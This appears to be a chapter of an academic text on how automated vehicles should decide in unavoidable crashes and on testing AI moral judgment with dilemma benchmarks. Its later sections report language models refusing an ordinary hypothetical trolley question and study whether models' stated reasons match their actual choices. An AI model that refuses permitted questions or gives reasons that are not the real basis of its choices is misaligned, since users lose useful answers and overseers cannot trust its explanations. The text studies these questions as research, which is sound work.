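In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2021) offers a different argument against swerving, addressed even to readers who think the bystander should turn the trolley. He compares two cases. In the first, a trolley is heading for five people, and someone can turn it left or right, killing one person either way. In the second, seven people are waiting to cross a road. One runs across and gets clear of an approaching car's lane, five follow too late, and one stays on the pavement. The car can't stop in time. It can hit the five, swerve right into the first runner, or swerve left into the person on the pavement.

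Swerving the car left seems clearly worse than swerving it right, whereas there is no obvious reason to prefer either side with the trolley. Lawlor's explanation is that the person on the car's left is on the pavement. He generalizes this into a constraint that a car may not save others by imposing more than a negligible risk on people in a "safe space", meaning people who are not somewhere they shouldn't be. Safe spaces include pavements, pedestrian crossings, the inside of the car and, more controversially, the clear side of the road that the first runner reached.

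The constraint limits what the car may do, but doesn't require it to make safe spaces as safe as possible. For example, the car doesn't have to drive into the path of another vehicle that is about to mount the pavement. It also doesn't have to work out who is to blame. If a freak wind blows two pedestrians into the road, they aren't to blame, but Lawlor still wouldn't let the car swerve into a third pedestrian to save them.

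This rule can lead to far more expected deaths than the alternative when the risks are unequal. Lawlor puts his own figures on Nyholm and Smids's case of the truck heading for a car with five passengers. If the car stays in lane, there is a 90 per cent chance of a collision, which would give each passenger a 40 per cent chance of dying. If it swerves, a pedestrian on the pavement has a 1 per cent chance of dying. Staying in lane therefore means 1.8 expected deaths and swerving means 0.01, but Lawlor thinks the car should still stay in lane. He compares swerving with a surgeon who saves five patients by performing, without consent, a procedure on a healthy man that has a 1 per cent chance of killing him. That would be wrong, so he thinks anyone who favours swerving has to explain the difference.

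One plausible explanation is that the surgeon uses the man's body to save the five, while the car would save its passengers just as well if the pavement were empty. Drivers also impose small risks on pedestrians all the time without asking them. Lawlor says only that a negligible risk is very significantly less than 1 per cent, so a team would have to choose the exact threshold, which would determine what the car does in many real crashes.

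Lawlor also answers the charge that it is irrational to want cars that save fewer lives. If cars swerve to save the larger group, a careful person on the pavement can die because five others ran into the road. If cars stay in lane, people have more control over their own safety and more reason to be careful, which might even reduce deaths. The maker could offer this argument to people who stepped out without looking, but it is less convincing as an explanation to the fallen cyclist, who may have been as careful as anyone.

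### Leaving it to chance

The physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum would have the car choose at random. In Orange's interview *Randomness*, he argues that no criterion will make the decision ethically flawless, and that designers should instead try to stop machines from becoming moral agents. He sees chance as a way of "removing the machine from the field of ethical judgement", though it does not undo the harm.

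Grinbaum illustrates this with a biblical story. Joshua has to find out who broke a divine ban, and God tells him to cast lots. The lot falls on Achan, who protests and then confesses. In Grinbaum's reading, Achan confesses because he realizes that the people's trust in the procedure is at stake.

Grinbaum's interviewer, Frédéric Serval, objected that computers can produce only pseudo-random numbers, which follow from a formula. Grinbaum replied that the choice need only appear random to the users. But users might lose trust if they found out that it wasn't. A maker could give a better reply, that if nobody can predict or influence the draw, the possible victims have equal chances in the sense that matters to them.

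A more serious difficulty is that designers still have to decide which paths enter the draw and with what odds. An even draw between two paths would ignore how many people are on each. If the choice is between five people and one, designers could instead have the car pick one of the six at random and save that person's group, which gives the five a five in six chance of being saved. *Recognize Everyone's Interests* (Scharding, 2020) defends an algorithm that will probably kill fewer people but does not decide on the basis of numbers alone, and a weighted lottery has that effect. One time in six, though, the car would kill five people to save one, and the good odds they had been given may not comfort their families.

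Chance is more attractive when the numbers are equal, but people may not want it even then. Grinbaum acknowledges that many people find random draws unacceptable and even unfair. Paulo and colleagues tested three dilemmas, in which a car had to kill either a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. Each participant could choose whom to save or choose an impartial rule, which was random choice, alternation or inaction, depending on the version. Most people preferred impartiality, and inaction was the most attractive way to achieve it. Staying on course is also partly a matter of chance, since nobody knows long in advance who will be in the lane.

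### Dividing confidence between moral views

A team that can't settle on one moral view may still find some views more plausible than others. In 2017, Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim suggested that programmers could treat this moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about the facts. For each option, they would multiply how bad it is on each view by their credence in that view, add the results, and choose the option with the lowest total. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, covers this approach in full.

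In the crash with the fallen cyclist, the designers counted harm on a swerving path *w* times as much as harm from braking. Suppose they give credence *p* to the view that *w* = 1, so that swerving makes no moral difference, and the remaining 1 − *p* to the view that *w* = 2. The expected weight is *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*, so the expected moral costs are:

- **Brake in lane:** 0.32
- **Swerve left:** 0.26 × (2 − *p*)
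- **Swerve right:** 0.22 × (2 − *p*)

Swerving left is always worse than swerving right, and swerving right is better than braking only if *p* is above about 0.545. A team that simply followed the likelier view would swerve right as soon as *p* passed 0.5. At *p* = 0.52, that team would swerve right, whereas weighing both views favors braking. The two methods disagree because swerving right by mistake when *w* = 2 is worse than braking by 0.12, while braking by mistake when *w* = 1 is worse than swerving right by only 0.10.

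This calculation assumes that a unit of cost means the same on both views, which philosophers dispute. On the second view, harm from swerving is twice as bad as harm from braking. The designers expressed this by doubling the harm from swerving, but they could have halved the harm from braking instead. Braking would then have a cost of 0.16 on that view, and the right swerve 0.22. The paths would keep the same order, but the extra cost of a mistaken swerve would be only 0.06, and the threshold would fall from 0.545 to 0.375. With *p* at 0.4, the car would brake on the first scale and swerve on the second. The designers could defend the first scale by saying that hitting someone in the lane is equally bad on both views, but someone else could say the same about hitting someone by swerving.

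Absolute prohibitions are harder to weigh against other views. If one view treats swerving into someone as infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-million credence in it makes swerving infinitely bad in expectation, and the other views no longer affect the decision.

When the views don't measure how bad each option is on a common scale, a team could use only each view's ranking of the options. MacAskill has proposed the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for every option it beats. The team multiplies the points by its credence in each view and adds them up. If *w* = 1, the order is right, left, brake. If *w* = 2, it is brake, right, left. With a credence of *p* in *w* = 1, the right swerve scores 1 + *p* and braking scores 2 − 2*p*, so the car swerves right if *p* is above one third. But if something blocks the left path, the threshold rises to one half, even though neither view ranked that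 path first. At *p* = 0.4, the car would swerve right if the left path were open and brake if it were blocked.

The team also needs a source for its credences. TU Delft describes a system by Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus that represents moral uncertainty with a latent class model, a statistical method that sorts people into groups by their choices. If the team used each group's size as its credence in that group's view, it would be treating popularity as evidence that a view is correct.

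The calculation can still help a team that doesn't trust any single version of it. In this crash, all the versions with finite costs give braking as the answer if *p* is below one third, and swerving right if it is above 0.545. The team has to argue about method only if its credence falls between those values.

### Letting the owner choose

Some writers would leave the decision to the person in the car. In The Conversation, the philosopher Jason Millar imagines a car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant. Millar compares this with medicine, where patients usually make their own end-of-life decisions, and thinks designers who decide for the occupant are being paternalistic. In 2017, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor described an "ethical knob" that would let passengers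 choose how much their own lives counted against other people's. The settings ran from altruistic through impartial to egoistic.

The comparison with medicine supports only part of this. A patient who refuses chemotherapy is deciding about their own life. An occupant who chooses to be sacrificed is doing something similar, but one who chooses to hit the child is deciding about someone else's life.

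Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that letting people choose their own settings could also leave everyone less safe. The table illustrates this with invented figures for your chance of dying, per million journeys, under each combination of settings.

| | Others choose impartial | Others choose egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| You choose impartial | 4 | 6 |
| You choose egoistic | 3 | 5 |

Each person is safer with the egoistic setting whatever the others choose, so everyone chooses it and faces a risk of 5. If they had all chosen the impartial setting, each would have faced a risk of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should make one setting mandatory for all cars. Lawlor agrees that the government shouldn't leave the choice to individuals and the market.

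The argument leaves open what the mandatory setting should be. Most people would not buy a car that might kill its occupants, so a mandatory impartial setting could put them off cars that are much safer than human drivers, and lead to more deaths than it prevented. Wallach points out that the long-term utilitarian choice might therefore be to protect the occupants. Pedestrians who don't own a car would have no setting to choose, and they might reasonably object to being put at greater risk because other people are reluctant to buy an impartial car.

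An owner and a regulator may also judge the same risk differently. In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, it will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of success. Suppose success there would save three people. Someone making this choice once might reasonably prefer the certain rescue. But over 100 such choices, always choosing the second accident would save 150 people on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below one in a thousand.

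In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whose perspective a machine should take. If a car acts for its owner, it may be appropriate to consider each choice on its own. If it acts for the designers and regulators responsible for the whole fleet, they have more reason to consider the combined effect of all the fleet's choices. An ethics setting lets owners decide, but it doesn't settle which perspective is appropriate.

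### Handing control to a person

A car could also try to avoid the decision by returning control to a human driver. Lawlor cites a report that drivers need up to three seconds to take over. In that time, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 42 metres, more than twice the distance it needs to stop. The driver would either receive control too late or have to deal with an emergency that the car could have avoided by braking. The driver might also get the blame despite having no real chance to act.

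Handover works better when the car can stop first. If fallen branches block the lane and the car could get past only by crossing a solid line, a remote operator can take a minute to decide. The car still needs a default for when no one responds, and according to Lawlor, German guidance is that the vehicle should then simply try to stop.

### What the German rules settle

The German government has tried to answer some of these questions. In September 2016, the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, announced that cars should damage property rather than injure people, that they must not classify people by features such as size or age, and that manufacturers would be liable. Dobrindt also set up an ethics commission, which published 20 rules in 2017. The opening rules concern overall safety. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan note in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* that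 the commission thought licensing automated cars was justifiable only if they were expected at least to reduce harm.

In rule 8, the commission said that real dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend on the particular situation and on how people behave in it, so nobody can fully standardize these decisions or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. A human driver who killed one person to save several would be acting unlawfully but might not be culpable. Courts make such judgments afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and the commission didn't think programmers could easily turn them into general instructions beforehand. It suggested that an independent public agency should collect the lessons from crashes.

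In Rule 9, the commission prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition, and any offsetting of victims against one another. It said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and that people involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not.

Rule 8 resembles LaCroix's position, because the commission denied that the choice between lives has a programmable answer. Rule 9 still limits the programming. Its last part seems to rule out the right swerve in the crash with the fallen cyclist, since the pedestrian on the pavement is probably uninvolved. Choosing between braking and the left swerve is harder. The left swerve has a lower total risk, so a team might justify it as a way to reduce injuries. But it lowers the cyclist's risk by raising the passenger's, which looks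 like offsetting one victim against another.

One way to reconcile these parts is to distinguish a general policy from a decision about known people. Before any crash, a policy that reduces injuries can lower everyone's risk, including that of the people it will eventually harm. This reasoning doesn't cover someone whose risk the policy raises from the start, such as a passenger who never cycles. The commission also said only that such programming may be justifiable, so one company could program its cars to swerve left and another to brake, and both could claim to follow the rule.

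In 2021, parliament turned some of this advice into law by amending the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The vehicles must have a system for avoiding and reducing harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and if it has to endanger one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The amendment omits the commission's statements about offsetting victims and sacrificing uninvolved people. It rules out a planner that favours the young, but doesn't settle whether five lives count for more than one or whether a car may mount the pavement to save them. Wallach had noticed a similar gap in Dobrindt's original rules, which left open whether a car could drive off a bridge with its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians.

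The commission's rules were only advice, but the 2021 provisions are binding in Germany. A 2022 European Union regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains the same ban on weighing personal characteristics. It also forbids ranking the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside. That would rule out the egoistic setting of an ethical knob, but it doesn't settle how to choose between two people outside the vehicle.

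### Comparing the methods

A method has to choose an action before the crash is over. It should also treat people fairly, let the maker explain the choice to the people it harms, and allow for correction.

| Method | Act in time | Fairness | Justification to those harmed | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking in lane | Yes | Ignores personal features, but also numbers | Everyone could have predicted it | Easy, using crash data |
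| Safe spaces | Yes, if the car can recognize them | Protects people who kept out of the way | Weak for people in the road through no fault of their own | Possible, by redefining the spaces |
| Chance | Yes | Gives equal or weighted chances | Weak if the larger group loses | Possible, by changing the odds |
| Expected moral cost | Yes, once the team has set its credences | Depends on the moral views it includes | Hard to explain to a family | Easy, as credences change |
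| Owner's setting | Yes | Gives other road users no say | Weak for people outside the car | Easy, but each owner decides |
| Human handover | Rarely | Depends on the person | Weak if the person had no time | Difficult, with no fixed rule to correct |
| Public rule | Only if it is specific enough | The same for every maker | Strong if those at risk had a say | Slow |

Unlike most of the other options, a public rule lets legislators choose among them. They could, for example, make braking the default, protect pavements and ban ethics settings. Companies would then have less to decide, and people at risk would know what to expect.

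In the crash with the fallen cyclist, a rule that protects the pavement rules out swerving right, so the car can only brake or swerve left. If braking is the default and the team allows exceptions based on expected moral cost, the car should swerve left only if 0.26 × (2 − *p*) is below 0.32. The designers would have to be more than about 77 per cent confident that swerving makes no moral difference. Few teams could be that confident, so the car would probably brake. The company could explain this to the cyclist's family and pay them compensation. It could also lower the speed at which its cars pass cyclists.

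## Testing a system with dilemmas

A team that makes braking the default still has to check that its cars brake. This is fairly easy in a simulator, because the team chose the rule and knows what the car should do in each test. Testing is harder when nobody wrote a rule, as with a language model, or when a regulator wants to know whether a system's choices are good, not just whether its makers intended them.

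### The case for scoring verdicts

Engineers test with dilemmas partly because they have few alternatives. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, surveyed attempts to build ethical behaviour into robots, drones and software. Researchers didn't agree on which moral theory to use, how to implement it or how to check the result. Many ran the system on a dilemma and counted the test a success if the system chose a particular option. Nallur accepts that the usual dilemmas cover few areas and may reflect technologists' biases, and suggests adding more dilemmas. The objection that dilemmas are the wrong tool altogether is harder to reconcile with engineers' need for an objective test, so Nallur expects engineers to keep using dilemmas until somebody proposes an alternative.

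One of Nallur's examples shows why some test is necessary. Vanderelst and Winfield gave a humanoid robot a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must protect people, obey orders and preserve itself, in that order. Before the robot acted, its software predicted the outcome and applied a penalty for any law the action would break. Nallur notes that a typing error in the code could reverse the robot's priorities. A test in which an order conflicts with someone's safety could expose that error, whether or not Asimov's laws are good ones. Mathematical proof can sometimes expose such errors too, but Dennis and colleagues needed four days to verify four properties of an autonomous aircraft.

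A test like this only compares the robot with its designers' intentions. Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018), in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, wanted benchmarks that would also show how good a system is at making ethical decisions. They distinguished three kinds of dilemma:

- **Dilemmas from moral philosophy**, such as the trolley problem. They found these "less interesting" as benchmarks, because nobody expects an AI system to compare moral theories.
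- **Common-sense dilemmas**, which are easy for people but not for machines. In an example from Stuart Armstrong, a system has to choose between baking its user a cake and killing them.
- **Machine dilemmas**, which arise only for artificial agents. Suppose a lorry can take control from a driver who is heading for a crowd. This would stop some terrorist attacks, but hijackers could then halt any lorry by standing in front of it, so the system has to judge when to intervene.

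Nobody disputes the answer to the cake case. A system that gets it wrong is clearly unfit for use, but getting it right shows very little. The lorry case is more informative because testers could vary the number of people in the road, or whether they are armed, and see what changes the system's choice. People may disagree about when the system should intervene, so the results would describe the system rather than score it.

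### Can a benchmark measure how ethical a system is?

Suppose a car agrees closely with the public's answers to the Moral Machine, and its maker advertises it as more ethical than a competitor's. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, use this example to argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is. Their argument goes roughly like this:

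1. A benchmark compares a system's outputs with a ground truth, meaning a set of correct answers.
2. Survey answers are a ground truth only about what people say, as LaCroix had already objected.
3. A ground truth about ethics would need moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, and researchers would need a way to know them.
4. Philosophers dispute whether there are any such facts. Emotivists think moral claims express attitudes, and error theorists think all moral claims are false. So researchers can't take the facts for granted.
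5. Even if moral facts exist, the world contains endless rare situations that no dataset covers. A chess program that meets an unfamiliar position may lose a game, but a car in an unfamiliar situation may kill someone.

The fourth step shows that researchers have assumed something they haven't established. The assumption could still be true, and LaCroix and Luccioni say they aren't arguing that it is false, so the claim that a benchmark is impossible depends on the fifth step. But that step applies to any test of a system that works in the open world. Software that detects pedestrians, for example, will encounter people in costumes that nobody photographed. Engineers still learn a lot from testing it, as long as they don't conclude that it will never fail.

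Some tests also need much less than the argument assumes. An emotivist can disapprove of killing the user as strongly as anyone else, and can write a test that a system fails if it kills the user. LaCroix and Luccioni consider a similar objection, that a vision system can learn to recognize unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that real pictures of unicorns supply the ground truth. But social conventions are real too, and LaCroix and Luccioni allow that there may be facts about them. They answer with LaCroix's earlier complaint that researchers seem to want to measure what is right.

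LaCroix and Luccioni's argument is strongest against giving a system a single score for how ethical it is. Imagine two systems that each handle 95 of 100 cases acceptably. One makes all its mistakes in cases about white lies, and the other in cases about killing. Nobody would call them equally ethical, but to rank them the tester has to decide how much each mistake matters, and that is a moral judgment the test can't supply. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about values than ethics, because this forces researchers to state which values they are measuring and whose.

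They are less fair to Bjørgen and colleagues, whom they list among researchers who use trolley-style problems as benchmarks, even though Bjørgen and colleagues mainly recommended the other two kinds.

### What researchers have measured

Most researchers who test language models still score the models' verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviews 69 studies of the models' moral competence published between 2020 and 2025.

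| What the researchers did | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scored verdicts | 68 | 99% |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
| Asked for reasons | 33 | 48% |
| Tested whether verdicts were consistent | 28 | 41% |
| Graded the quality of the reasoning | 27 | 39% |
| Tested whether verdicts were reasonable | 10 | 15% |
| Tested whether the model could tell that it needed more information | 3 | 4% |
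| Tested whether the stated reasons were the real basis of the verdict | 0 | 0% |

Snoswell and colleagues think reference answers are usually the wrong target, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. Taking the majority answer to each question doesn't solve this, since those answers can contradict each other even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three people agree that a promise should be kept if it is binding and keeping it would harm nobody, and broken otherwise. The first thinks a particular promise meets both conditions. The second thinks it is binding but harmful to keep, and the third thinks it is harmless to keep but not binding. By two votes to one, the group holds that the promise is binding, that keeping it is harmless, and that it should be broken. A model that matched all three of these reference answers would contradict itself.

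Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model behaves like a reasonable agent. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should give adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. They also object that researchers give models neatly packaged cases, which they compare to doing "99% of the work" for the model. In a typical test, a model reads three sentences about an employee who finds that a colleague has falsified safety records. An agent at work might have to sort 300 emails, one of which contains the evidence, without being told to look for a moral problem.

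A recent study of model size illustrates the trouble with reference answers. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 versions of language models and measured how far the effects of nine factors on their answers were from the effects on human answers. A model with ten times as many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, was on average about 21 per cent closer. The study measures only agreement with the human survey, though Takemoto describes the change as an improvement in moral judgment. A model that matched the public on seven factors but ignored gender and social status would be about 0.37 away from the human result, while one that matched all nine, including the public's preference for executives over homeless people, would be at zero.

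### One dilemma in four wordings

A reference answer is of little use if the model's reply depends on the wording of the question. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, gave more utilitarian replies to trolley cases than GPT-4o, which does not. They wondered whether models would become more utilitarian as their reasoning improved. But they used only one prompt for each case and called for further research.

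In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated their test on four OpenAI models and then tried different wordings. The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or no. Other versions reversed the order of "Yes" and "No", described the case in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Himmelreich collected 100 replies to each wording, and did the same for the footbridge case. The table gives the percentage of replies that endorsed sacrificing one person to save five.

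| | Original | Order reversed | Case described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trolley** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| **Footbridge** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
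| o3 (reasoning) | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever every time when the prompt described the case in full, but someone who used only the original wording would conclude that it mostly opposes doing so. On the trolley case, then, the reasoning models were more consistent but not more utilitarian. On the footbridge case, they endorsed the sacrifice more often than the other models when the prompt described the case, so Pfeffer and colleagues were partly right.

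The table also shows why a high score needs checking. GPT-4o-mini endorsed pulling the lever in nearly every reply, but it still answered "Yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No". At least some of its apparent support for pulling the lever therefore came from a tendency to say yes.

All four models are now well behind the newest ones, so the method matters more than the percentages. The label "utilitarian" may also be too strong. Himmelreich notes that people who endorse such sacrifices don't always have the impartial concern for others that utilitarianism requires, and some have rather selfish attitudes.

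### Refusals

Of GPT-4o's replies, 14 per cent favoured pulling the lever, 17 per cent opposed it, and 69 per cent were refusals or gave no clear answer. Counting that last group as opposition gives 14 per cent support, while discarding it gives 45 per cent (14 out of 31). A reader couldn't tell from either figure that the model endorses pulling the lever almost every time under other wordings.

Himmelreich argues that these refusals are a safety behaviour, not a moral judgment. He thinks "Should I pull the lever?" triggers them because it sounds like a request for advice about killing someone. The refusals disappeared when he asked whether pulling the lever was permissible. Even in some of the original replies, GPT-4o said it could not give a straightforward answer and then discussed the dilemma at length.

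The distinction seems right, but the request for advice can't be the only cause of the refusals. The version that described the case in full still asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered yes every time. Perhaps the refusals came from combining a request for advice with a case that the prompt named but didn't describe. "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are also different questions, so some of the change in responses might reflect the difference between what is required and what is only permitted.

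Someone could also object that refusing to answer is itself a moral stance, since developers may have good reasons to train a model not to advise people on whom to kill. Himmelreich replies that a refusal still wouldn't show the model's view of the trolley case. A tester can accept both points by reporting refusals as a separate result.

### Changes over nine days

Himmelreich also found, without looking for it, that GPT-4o's answers changed within nine days. On 5 March 2026, it endorsed pulling the lever in 30 per cent of 1,000 replies to the original prompt. On 14 March, it did so in 14 per cent of 100 replies, with the same prompt, settings and model version. The smaller second sample can't plausibly account for such a large drop. Pfeffer and colleagues had found 41.5 per cent with that version in their earlier study.

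OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or other software around the model. Himmelreich can't confirm this, because he didn't save the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI sends with each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. If a company buys access to a model that passes a test in early March, the result may no longer apply two weeks later, even if the model's name and version number are the same.

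### Telling a real change from noise

Language models generate text partly at random, so a different verdict on a reworded dilemma isn't always due to the rewording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) estimated the size of this effect by asking four models the same questions three times. It used 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask who was in the wrong. With the wording unchanged, the models' verdicts differed between runs in 4 to 13 per cent of cases.

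Small edits, such as changing the weather in the story, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is mostly within that range. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent, so that effect is probably real. How the researchers asked for the verdict mattered even more. They asked for an explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, or gave the story with no instructions. A model gave the same verdict under all three methods in only 35.7 per cent of the cases tested.

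The last figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary questions. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from four categories of blame, including one where nobody was at fault, and those cases were especially unstable. When the prompt had no instructions, a second model had to turn free-form advice into a verdict, and two human readers agreed on how to label such advice only 66 per cent of the time.

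A changed verdict isn't always a mistake. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models blamed narrators more when the narrators added that they had reacted this way before. The researchers treat the added sentence as a persuasive cue that leaves the conflict unchanged, but a sensible friend might also take a pattern of behaviour into account. Testers, like designers of paired cases, have to decide beforehand which changes should make no difference.

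### Scoring the reasons instead

Process scoring means grading the considerations and reasoning a system gives, rather than the option it selects. Its appeal is that two people can disagree about what a car should do and still agree that a good answer would mention the pedestrian. In one of the most ambitious attempts, Chiu, Lee and colleagues built *MoReBench* (2025), which works as follows:

1. The researchers collected 1,000 scenarios. In 59 per cent of them, the model advises a person, such as someone whose friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care. In the others, it acts for itself, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.
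2. For each scenario, an expert wrote a rubric, a list of at least 20 criteria for good reasoning. A second expert reviewed it. There were 53 experts, mostly with doctorates, and they wrote 23,018 criteria in all.
3. The expert gave each criterion a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful.
4. A language model acts as judge and decides, criterion by criterion, whether a reply meets it.
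5. A reply scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse.

An invented rubric for the crash with the fallen cyclist shows how this could work. It has only four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Notes that swerving right endangers an uninvolved pedestrian | +3 |
| Compares the total risk of the three paths | +2 |
| Recommends a definite action | +1 |
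| Treats the pedestrian's age as a reason to hit them | −3 |

If a reply's score is the share of the total weight it earns, one that meets the first two criteria and avoids the last earns 8 of the 9 points, or 89 per cent. A reply that recommends braking and one that recommends swerving left could both score 100 per cent.

Chiu and colleagues tested whether their rubrics were neutral in this way. For 30 scenarios, they had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with no significant difference. Thirty cases can't rule out a small bias, but a large one seems unlikely.

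The researchers then scored the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering. The table gives the average share of criteria the models satisfied.

| Aspect of reasoning | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Giving a clear, well-supported process | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helping to find a way through the dilemma | 50.1% |
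| Explaining how the considerations bear on one another | 47.9% |

The high figure for avoiding harm is less impressive than it looks, because a reply can satisfy a negative criterion by leaving something out. Negative criteria carry about a tenth of the benchmark's total weight, so even an empty reply would get about 10 out of 100 under this scoring. In several families of models, the smaller ones scored higher. Chiu and colleagues suggest that this is because the smaller models wrote out more of their reasoning, so they also report a score adjusted for length. For many commercial models, the researchers had only a summary of the reasoning, so a consideration missing from the summary may have been present in the full reasoning.

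Process scoring does not require a single correct verdict, but someone still has to decide that the pedestrian's risk deserves three points and a definite recommendation only one.

### A dispute about the rubrics

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are, because a model answering an open question has no reason to list every consideration it could think of. They therefore asked models to write rubrics, as the experts had. Across 100 cases, rubrics by three leading models captured between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the weighted content of the experts' rubrics. The same models' ordinary answers had scored about 70.

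However, four much smaller models captured between 81.2 and 86.2 per cent, although their ordinary answers scored below 60. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of what matters morally. Another explanation is that a long list of general considerations will match most items on any rubric. A researcher could test this by comparing each model's list with the human rubric for a different dilemma. If the lists still captured most of that rubric, the high scores would show little about how well the models understood the original dilemma.

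Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the human criteria are too specific. Under the experts' instructions, each criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44 per cent of the criteria broke this rule and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then accepted or replaced. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Making criteria more general nearly always raises scores, so the increase doesn't show that the original criteria were faulty. The experts were also told to make each criterion specific to its dilemma, and the revision favours another instruction over that one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models whose scores rose. After the revision, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, which suggests that the test no longer distinguishes well between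 them.

Still, Zhu and Lazar are right that a score of 60 or 70 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. The strong arguments that experts wrote for Chiu and colleagues, which were only about 500 words long, scored little more than half the maximum, so a good human answer can fall far short of full marks. Zhu and Lazar also concede that this kind of rubric cannot test whether a model's recommendation follows from the considerations it lists.

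### Do the reasons match the choice?

A model could mention everything that matters and then choose on some other basis. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (*Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, 2026) tried to detect this by comparing the reasons that 13 models gave in six dilemmas with the options they chose. A language model assigned each reply to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following rules, to universal principles. About 86 per cent of the replies were at the top two stages, compared with roughly 20 per cent for people.

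For most models, the reasons and choices broadly matched. The overall association was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to fit a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself.

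The evidence for this is fairly weak. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man considers stealing a drug to save his wife, and a person at any stage might say he should or shouldn't. It is therefore unclear how a choice can belong to a lower stage than the reason for it. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the automated classifications against human ones, and that training may reward the kind of language Kohlberg ranked highest. The study also recorded only the models' stated choices, not their actions.

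Paired cases offer a more direct test. Suppose a model recommends that the car swerve, and the stated reason is that fewer people would be hurt. The tester then changes the numbers so that swerving would hurt more people. If the model still recommends swerving but gives a different reason, the number of people hurt probably didn't determine its first answer. If the recommendation changes, that is some evidence that the number mattered. The tester should repeat both versions enough times to account for random variation in the answers.

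If a planner gives no reasons, engineers can test it for hidden weights and compare the results with the reasons in the company's documentation.

### What each score supports

What a result means depends partly on the system's job. An adviser leaves the decision to a person, while an agent makes it.

| Result | For an adviser | For an agent that must act |
|---|---|---|
| Passes easy cases | It meets a minimum standard | The same, if testers watched it act |
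| Matches reference verdicts | Its advice resembles the opinion of whoever supplied them | It may choose as they would, in cases like those in the test |
| Has a high process score | It can help users notice what matters | It may still choose badly |
| Gives the same verdict across wordings and dates | Users with the same problem get similar advice | It is more predictable, but could be consistently wrong |
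| Changes its choice when its stated reason no longer applies | Users can judge the advice partly by its reasons | Supervisors can use its reasons to anticipate what it will do |
| Refuses | This may be appropriate | Its inaction has consequences too |

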